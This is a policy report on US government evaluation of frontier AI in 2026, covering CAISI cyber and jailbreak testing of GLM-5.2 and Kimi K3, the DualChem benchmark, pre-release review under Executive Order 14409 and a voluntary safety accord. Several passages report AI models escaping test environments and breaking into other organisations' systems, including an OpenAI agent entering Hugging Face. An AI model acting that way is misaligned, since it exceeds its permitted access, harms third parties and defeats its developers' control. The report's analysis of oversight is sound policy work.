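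GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June. It refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI's testers added a jailbreak, but it never refused to develop an attack in the ten ExploitBench tasks they gave it. Its safeguards seem to respond more to how a request is worded than to what the work could do. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models.

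These results are a lower bound on the risk, because CAISI tested only what a user can achieve through prompts. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can also retrain or alter it to remove the refusals.

CAISI and the UK institute jointly assessed Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

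However, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a foothold and directs it to attack. The simulation is easier than most real networks because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate route to the goal. Four closed models had already completed it, the best in seven of ten attempts. But Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within days, after which no one could withdraw the model.

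The two institutes ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and the model's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench. Scores can also differ between reports. GLM-5.2 got 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one, so a difference of two or three points may not be meaningful.

### How CAISI estimates China's lag

CAISI's best-known figure comes from its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI gets such figures with a method inspired by *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. The method treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question.

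Model *i* has an ability θᵢ and task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If ability and difficulty are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Each subject area counts equally, and so does each benchmark within an area.

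CAISI rates models' abilities on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half of the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI estimates how many months a model lags by comparing it with older American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results showed the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of only two months.

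The disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report, while CAISI committed to its list before it saw the results and included two non-public tests. Training a model on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident, can raise its score without making it more useful.

The scores do not show that DeepSeek did this. Its model scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on the private PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had a similar drop, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may be harder for weaker models. CAISI's estimate is still more credible than DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek had an obvious reason to choose tests that favored its model and CAISI fixed its list in advance.

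The lag can also vary by subject. GLM-5.2 appeared six weeks after the DeepSeek report. Overall, it matched GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, but in cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older. CAISI's method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything, and the result depends on which subjects CAISI includes and on giving them equal weight. The 28-point margin of error for DeepSeek V4 Pro does not account for those choices. CAISI's chart also uses only publicly released American models, so it leaves out any lead that companies hold in unreleased ones.

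### Measurement and trade policy

Lutnick gave critics good reason to suspect that these reports also serve trade policy. When CAISI published the first DeepSeek evaluation, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department promotes American technology exports, and the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study Chinese models in particular.

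CAISI's numbers are more credible than its rhetoric. It probably would not have published some of its price findings if it were adjusting results to help American companies sell their products. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026 the comparison had reversed, and CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 probably resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models.

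The technical choices also look fair. CAISI reproduced some of the developers' scores to check that it had set up their models correctly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt, so an evaluator that wanted a Chinese model to look bad could have left it out, and few readers would have noticed.

CAISI's handling of safeguards is more open to criticism. It tested American models with the outer layer of safeguards off, which is reasonable for a study of danger. But customers cannot buy GPT-5.5 in that form, so the comparison can overstate how useful American models are for legitimate security work. According to a letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), OpenAI models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into another company's network. That company had to investigate the breach with a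 Chinese model because the American ones refused too many requests.

Trade policy has more influence over which models get a public report. CAISI tests American models under its agreements, but its main reports are about Chinese ones. A business comparing suppliers can find a federal report on DeepSeek's weaknesses, but for an American model it has to rely largely on information from the developer and from testers outside the US government. The critics are right about this, even if every published score is accurate.

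### DualChem

Chemistry was the weakest part of CAISI's public record until 28 October 2026, when Scale AI released a benchmark called DualChem. Scale built it under a February 2025 research agreement with CAISI, and the government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

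Earlier chemistry benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise from the wording. DualChem's questions are *dual-use*, meaning the same answer could help someone make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. Typical accuracy was about 50%, and the best models reached roughly 67%.

The models were better at chemistry than at judging how serious a question was, and their ratings often differed from the experts'. Even when a model flagged a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered it. Scale's researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

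Chemists ask dual-use questions every day, and a model that refused all of them would be useless in a laboratory, so answering one is not always a mistake. It is more worrying that the models' own risk ratings had so little effect on whether they answered. A developer who wants to make a model safer by teaching it to recognise danger would also have to teach it to act on the danger it recognises.

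DualChem does not show how much a model would help a beginner, although Scale presents that as one of its aims. To measure this *uplift*, researchers would have to compare people who use a model with people who do not, preferably on practical tasks. A model that is right half the time might help a careful user a great deal, but it might ruin the work of someone who cannot spot its errors.

Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also makes the test difficult for outsiders to check. The company has a commercial interest in the approach, since it earns money from building evaluations and has offered to repeat the exercise in any field the government wants.

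### The halt in publication

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the new executive order on frontier models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models internally and share results with other agencies. The order gave the security agencies their own classified cyber benchmarks, and some officials thought it assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

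The pause was not complete, since the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out in July, after the reported instruction. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but cites the company's market value on 17 July, so it probably came out later. No public document explains why these two reports went ahead. They may have had special permission, or the pause may have applied mainly to American models. In November ABC News carried the Associated Press report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

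Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings "to the extent possible" and to have it work alongside the NSA (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

The five Democratic senators wrote on 3 August, mainly about the government's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They asked which public standards the administration uses to decide that a model is too dangerous, and what CAISI's role is. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in benchmarking and how a company could challenge a decision with its own technical evidence. They asked for a reply within 30 days.

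Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, questioned Lutnick more directly about the center in a letter of 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked why CAISI's reports had been blocked and why the page about the testing agreements had been removed. He also asked whether CAISI would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, as the AI Action Plan directs, and set a deadline of 1 September.

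The June instruction does not fully explain the missing censorship results. CAISI reported on censorship in both of its 2025 evaluations, but the DeepSeek V4 Pro report of 1 May 2026, published at least a month before the reported pause, had no such section. CAISI may have run the tests without publishing the results, or dropped the tests because its small staff had more urgent work.

No reply to either August letter had become public by early December. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in October that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Khanna and the senators belong to the minority party, so they cannot easily force a department to answer.

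### Secrecy and publication

The public can still see some of the UK AI Security Institute's work on American models, because the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish list vulnerabilities it found. These documents list nothing from the US center.

The British institute has no direct regulatory power either. It has a much larger budget and, by Transformer's count, more than three times CAISI's staff, so CAISI would probably publish less even without a pause. But a small budget does not explain why officials would stop reports that the staff had already written.

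The center has good reasons to keep parts of an evaluation secret. A detailed account of a successful attack can help criminals repeat it, and a private test loses its value once developers can train on the questions. Companies also share unreleased models voluntarily, and they may stop if they expect the government to publish a damaging result just before a launch.

Most of these concerns are about a test's details and timing. CAISI already protects such details with PortBench, publishing the scores but not the tasks. It could delay a report until the developer has released the model and fixed the worst flaws. A general pause on publishing also keeps less information from foreign adversaries when the companies' own documents describe what the British institute found in the same products.

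Publication also protects against political pressure, because officials find it harder to soften a result when outside researchers can examine the method. That protection has mattered more since August 2026, when the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy. The new version drops commitments to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter mainly concerns economic and census statistics, but the policy covers the whole department. The Office of Senator Wyden (2026) released a similar letter that lists NIST among the agencies at risk. Neither letter alleges that anyone changed an AI evaluation.

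The better policy would be to publish scores, methods and limits after a model's release and to keep attack instructions and test questions private. Results that depend on classified intelligence would remain secret. CAISI followed roughly this approach with Chinese models, and nothing about the method prevents it from doing the same with American ones.

### The proposal for an independent clearinghouse

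Some critics would rather not depend on one government office for evaluation results. In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed an independent clearinghouse in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. They compare AI developers with carmakers, whose customers do not have to rely on the company's word about safety, and with listed companies, whose investors do not have to rely on the company's word about its accounts. AI developers, however, test their own models or choose who does.

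Under the proposal, a federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditing firms against minimum standards and supervise them. When a developer wanted an audit, the clearinghouse would pick the auditor. This would reduce a conflict of interest, because an auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

Developers that opt in would pay for the system through industry fees, which are also meant to give new auditing firms a steady income. Taxpayers would probably still have to cover some of the cost of setting up the clearinghouse and supervising the auditors, especially in the first years, before many companies had joined. Developers would also have to commit staff time and accept the risk of showing an unreleased model to another outside firm. Large companies could manage this easily, but a small developer might find a full audit expensive.

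The opt-in design is the weakest point. A developer that expects a bad audit can stay out, just as it can refuse to sign an agreement with CAISI. The fees would make joining even less attractive, unless customers or insurers began to demand an audit. The draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan goes further by requiring frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, although they could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

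Garcia and Siegel Singh favour private auditors partly because the Supreme Court has made it harder for federal agencies to act as independent experts. Yet a federal clearinghouse would face some of the same political pressure as CAISI. An administration could protect a favoured company by changing the accreditation standards or influencing which auditor gets which audit. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the rules for assigning auditors into the statute and requiring the clearinghouse to publish a summary of every audit.

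## Pre-release review by security agencies and the companies' accord with the White House

Since June 2026, the federal government has had a second way to examine frontier models before release, separate from CAISI's testing agreements. Security agencies run this review, which mainly assesses a model's ability to break into computer systems. Developers take part voluntarily, but the government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI that summer made many observers question how voluntary it was.

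### From Mythos Preview to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale because it was unusually good at hacking. The company gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

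Exploiting a software flaw, or turning it into a working break-in, used to take skilled people days or weeks, which gave everyone else time to install a fix. A model that can do this in hours removes most of that time, so it matters a great deal whether defenders or attackers get such a model first.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner and published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces the June order to the Mythos announcement. The order's procedure closely resembles what Anthropic did on its own in April, when it held the model back and let defenders use it first. The main change is that the government now gets the model before the defenders do.

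President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about protecting computers from AI-assisted attacks. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defences of federal systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, so that several organisations do not scan the same program at once, and to decide which repairs are most urgent. The attorney general is to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws. Only section 3, which takes up less than a page, deals with the release of new models.

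### How a model would go through the process

Under section 3, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a *covered frontier model*, but it is not required to. A developer might ask, for example, if it expects the model to be much better at hacking than its last one.

Whether a model reaches the threshold depends on a classified set of tests. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA are responsible for developing the tests. They consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, which acts through the director of NIST. The agencies may share results with developers "as appropriate". Because the tests are secret, a company cannot run them beforehand to see how close its model is to the threshold, or train a model to score low on them.

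The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, had a say in how the process would work, but it is not among those consulted here, so the order gives it no say in the determination itself.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Conditions cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders, and limit how officials may use the model. The order sets no passing standard and no consequence for a bad result, so a developer could in principle learn that its model is extremely dangerous and still release it.

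*Trusted partners* are the organisations that get a covered model early. The developer and the government choose them together to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A company that runs power stations, for example, could use the model to find security flaws in its network before criminals have the same tool. The order does not define who can be trusted or limit how long this stage may last. The 30-day limit therefore applies only to the government's early access, and the wait before public release could be much longer.

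The developer then releases the model to everyone else on a date it chooses. Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order does not mention CAISI, and a developer could complete all these steps without dealing with it. CAISI's agreements with developers continue alongside the new process, and its methods may have influenced that process. Before the details were settled, Semafor reported that officials were expected to model the new reviews on evaluations already under way.

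### The framework that nobody may copy

Section 3 left the working details to a voluntary framework that officials had to design with the developers by 1 August. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported the same day that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it.

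Officials went through the document with companies in Washington on 4 August, at a meeting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were due to attend. Industry had already commented on a draft, but officials did not let anyone at the meeting scan or photograph the final text, so the companies have had to work partly from memory, according to Axios. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

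The public knows about the framework from people who attended the meetings. They told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed one with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks". It does not clearly define either term. During the government's 30 days, the model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on which employees have access. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which makes the test results more realistic but leaves less time to fix anything the testers find.

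This definition differs from the order's, which depends on cyber capability alone, whether a model is open or closed. The framework excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. The exclusion has a practical justification, since the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones and a small open-source developer may have no secure facility for a government review. But developers can't withdraw or repair published weights as they can a closed model, and review before release is most valuable when the release is irreversible. The exclusion will therefore be harder to justify as open models improve.

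The definition also gives companies little guidance. One of Axios' sources summarised it as the government telling companies, in effect, that they know when they are making a new frontier model. A large laboratory that talks to officials every week can probably work with that, but a company outside the meetings may not know whether it should volunteer. Semafor reported industry concern that such companies would not take part because they know too little about the process.

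The framework has no published list of signatories. According to Forlini (2026), only a select group of companies, which may choose to participate, know its details. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reports that, in the week of the order, the company announced it would comply.

There is little public record of the process being used. In early September a White House official said work with industry on implementation was continuing. Around the same time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's own highest level of cyber risk. Yet people involved told Axios that basic questions about the process remained open, including how a company contacts the government and who reviews the model. Astra is the kind of model the order was written for, but the public cannot tell whether the NSA designated it or what any review found.

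A British test gives some idea of what the secret benchmarks might measure. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute also disclosed that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

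According to Axios, the final framework has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes real-world harm. This gap is as important as the one on test results. An unreleased model had already caused such harm when an OpenAI agent broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but Congress has passed no equivalent.

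#### Who gains from the secrecy

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of groups from the left and right that has asked the White House to publish the framework. It also notes that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stricter federal rules, called the framework a rulebook for keeping companies from endangering the public. The group argued that such a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it.

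Secrecy makes sense for the benchmarks, which are the only part of the process the order classifies. The order neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework, much of which seems administrative. A developer could learn whom to contact, how officials must store a model and how to dispute a decision without learning anything useful for an attack.

Tech Policy Press proposes keeping the classified tests and adding a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but it is a crude guide because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less of it. A capability screen would be more accurate but would need regular updates. Either screen would help a newcomer more than the current arrangement does.

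### Whether the process amounts to licensing

Conner charges that the Trump administration now in effect runs a licensing system, with officials deciding what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. This criticism comes from the right as well as the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the scheme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute used similar words.

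On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, while Conner writes that it removed the public's access. Both are probably right, because export controls are aimed at foreign users, but a company that cannot quickly verify its customers' nationality may have to shut out all of them.

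On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it would limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and said that officials had requested this limit. It had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

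The table compares the order with these events, using features that licensing systems normally have.

| Feature | Terms of the order | Events of June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval needed before release | None | OpenAI delayed its broad launch until officials agreed |
| Requirements known in advance | Classified threshold for coverage, no standard for release | No public standard |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days of government access, no limit on the partner stage | 12 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its reported clearance |
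| Penalty for going ahead | None | No penalty under the order, but export controls on Anthropic under a separate power |
| Right to challenge a decision | None created | No procedure announced |

OpenAI's experience looks like licensing in every respect except that the company had no legal duty to wait. It had a finished product it wanted to sell, waited at the government's request, and launched after officials agreed. It could have refused, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, and Conner reasonably concludes that this affected its decision.

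The evidence about Anthropic supports a weaker conclusion than the one Conner draws. He presents the export controls as punishment for not complying with the government's requests, but the order's framework did not exist yet, so Anthropic had no procedure to refuse. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. An official who feared that foreign hackers would use the model had a reason to act quickly, regardless of any opinion of the company. The episode does prove that the government can stop a release when it wants to, and every developer now has to plan for that.

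Some lawyers rightly doubted that the order itself could lead to licensing. Just Security argued that a permit system would need a new statute or an existing one, which the order does not invoke, and that courts would quickly block any attempt without such backing. But the Commerce Department already had export powers under a separate statute. The order's disclaimer about licensing covers only what section 3 authorises, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The president can therefore keep his promise not to create a licence under the order while the department uses its export powers to similar effect.

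"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of GPT-5.6's case, but it is too strong for the field as a whole, because companies with less advanced models are largely outside the process and the framework excludes open models. The evidence comes almost entirely from the weeks before officials finished the framework. How well the description fits now depends on whether companies have since chosen their own release dates for covered models or waited for approval each time.

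A formal licence would in some ways be easier on developers. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do before officials would accept the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. A licensing statute would have to set a standard, and a company that met it could go to court if officials still refused approval.

The informal system also leaves room for favouritism. Conner imagines an administration that treats the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election, or one that holds back a company's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested releases its own. There is no evidence that either has happened. In July, however, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that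 the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Early access to a model that finds flaws in software is valuable, and the secrecy would make it hard to discover who received it through favouritism.

### The NSA as author and judge

The order places unusual trust in one agency, the NSA. Its director makes the "determination" of how capable a model must be before it counts as covered. A later clause leaves "the Federal Government" to decide whether a particular model qualifies, but the NSA will probably have a large say in that decision too, because it shares responsibility for the classified tests with the Treasury and CISA. If so, it would be judging models by its own standard and would have little reason to admit that the standard is wrong.

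Government agencies commonly both set requirements and decide who meets them, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. But the FDA publishes its rules after taking comments, and a manufacturer can challenge its decisions in court. The NSA's threshold, by contrast, is secret, and the order creates no right to contest a result.

The NSA also has its own uses for the models it reviews. It protects sensitive government networks and breaks into foreign ones to gather intelligence. A model that is excellent at hacking is useful for both, and the review gives the agency early access to it. The order allows for limits on how officials may use a model during the review, but outsiders cannot see how strict they are because the framework is unpublished. Still, there is a good argument for the agency's role, since few other bodies know as much about advanced attacks, and testers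 without that knowledge might set the threshold in the wrong place.

One remedy would be to let the NSA set the threshold and have outside assessors with security clearances decide whether a model passes it. These assessors would gain nothing from a designation, and they might notice when a test is faulty. The cost would be moderate because they could work in existing classified facilities. But giving another group access to an unreleased model would increase the risk of a leak. The assessors would also be less independent than they seem if the NSA picked them and controlled their clearances.

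CAISI is the obvious candidate for an outside assessor, because it already takes part in classified testing and knows the developers. It is a weaker candidate since its leaders moved closer to the White House in the autumn. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wants a civilian-led system for frontier AI, would go further and take oversight away from the national security agencies. That would need an act of Congress, whereas the president could add outside assessors by amending his order.

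Assessors could confirm that a model passed the threshold, but not that the threshold was sensible. Someone outside the NSA would have to review the threshold from time to time, and the congressional intelligence committees are well placed to do it because they can see classified material.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September several developers had lost control of their models during tests. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. The administration responded with a voluntary agreement under which the companies check themselves.

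Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump published the accord on his social network, Truth Social, as one page of text and one page of signatures. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six companies.

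Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and *alignment*, which means whether it behaves as its developers intend. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep the model from getting into other computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
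3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

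The design resembles the one banks use to control financial risk, and it addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The fourth layer should bring such warnings to directors who do not run the product teams. How much that helps depends on the directors. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so a committee there can question him but would struggle to overrule him.

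The accord's weakest part is outside monitoring. According to Mascellino, the auditors report to the company's board, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino mentions no duty to publish an audit or send it to CAISI or another agency. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. If a company announced that it followed the accord and then did not, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to sue it for deceiving customers, but the commission would first have to learn of the violation.

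The word "independent" also needs a definition. A developer that picks its own auditor creates the conflict of interest that the proposed evaluation clearinghouse is meant to reduce. An outside evaluator may need weeks of access to internal systems to judge whether the controls work. A company could meet the wording of the accord with much less access.

The signatories understand the accord differently. Amodei, the best-known advocate of slower development among them, told reporters that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg also presented it as a beginning that the whole industry could accept, and detailed its layers of auditing, as reported in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that the job was done.

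These differences matter because the accord sets no deadlines for resolving them. An early sign that the accord works would be a signatory naming its outside auditor and publishing even a short summary of the auditor's findings. Without that, customers can rely only on the companies' own claims that the four layers exist.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, Trump used a Truth Social post to announce the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes its job as bringing together the government's work on AI and its dealings with industry and public groups.

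Clayton answers to the president, and the force presumably does too. Authority within the force is less clear because Vice President JD Vance, a member, outranks its leader.

Choosing Clayton gave the intelligence agencies another important role in AI policy. As director of national intelligence, he oversees the NSA, although its director also answers to the defence secretary. Clayton is thus responsible for both relations with the AI companies and oversight of the agency that sets the threshold for covering their models. This could help a company stuck between two departments. It also makes it less likely that anyone in the process will speak for customers or researchers who want more openness, even though the force is supposed to consult the public.

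### The request to pause cryptography research

The government can also influence companies without an order or framework. By June, Axios' *AI+ Government* was describing a "shadow AI policy", in which officials shape the industry through individual interventions without spelling out the rules. A case from early December involves research rather than a model release.

OpenAI and Anthropic used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, private messages and state secrets unreadable to outsiders, and told the government about them. The NSA then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The New York Times first reported the request, and Digg summarised the report in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

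On 5 December the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. It did not announce a pause. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The NSA had a serious reason to ask, because if an attack on a widely used cipher became public before a replacement existed, criminals and foreign governments could read data that people believed was safe. But the agency also intercepts foreign communications, and an unrepaired weakness can be more useful for that than a repaired one. A small team working with the NSA would give the agency an early look at each discovery and perhaps some influence over when it is made public.

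Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). If she is right, a pause by two American companies would mostly delay the people trying to build replacements. The case for a pause is stronger if these companies are well ahead of everyone else, because a pause of a few months would then give governments and banks time to prepare.

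Executive Order 14409 provides no basis for the request because it covers access to models, not research results. The companies could legally refuse. But the NSA, which made the request, also sets the threshold for reviewing their next models, and the companies have seen what happened to Anthropic in June. It is unclear from the statement how much this influenced them. They may have restricted access to their findings because the NSA asked, or because any careful researcher would have done the same.

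## NIST's voluntary guidance on managing AI risk

Most organisations that use AI get written advice from the federal government, mostly from NIST, on how to choose, test and supervise AI systems. They will never send a model to CAISI or the NSA for testing. The central document is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST released on 26 January 2023. Hospitals, banks and software companies can all use it, but the framework itself doesn't require them to. NIST has since added more specialised documents, though several of them exist only as drafts.

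### How NIST writes guidance

NIST cannot order companies to follow its advice, so it tries to win their agreement while drafting it. It often begins with a *request for information*, a published list of questions that anyone may answer. Staff then hold workshops or circulate a short concept paper before writing a full draft. The public has a fixed period to comment, usually one to three months, after which NIST publishes another draft or a final version.

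Congress ordered the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). NIST finished the framework just over two years after the Act became law.

NIST develops its guidance slowly for this technology. On 14 May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on how to handle AI incidents, meaning attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse or malfunction. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report from the workshop on 2 November. The report lists an update of NIST's incident-response guidelines as future work, so the advice a security team would use during such a break-in still has to be drafted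 and opened for comment.

NIST can move faster when it revises an existing text. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft of its updated taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and gave the public until 18 December to comment. The draft is numbered SP 2400-102, while the previous edition was AI 100-2. CAISI's draft on measuring uplift is SP 2400-801, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST seems to be dropping "AI" from its document numbers and from the rest of its vocabulary. Older publications keep their names, so readers will have to search under both the old and new names.

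Private standards organisations write formal technical standards. NIST is trying to speed up their work by giving them "zero drafts", texts that they can start from. By March 2026, NIST had released outlines of two zero drafts, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting datasets and models.

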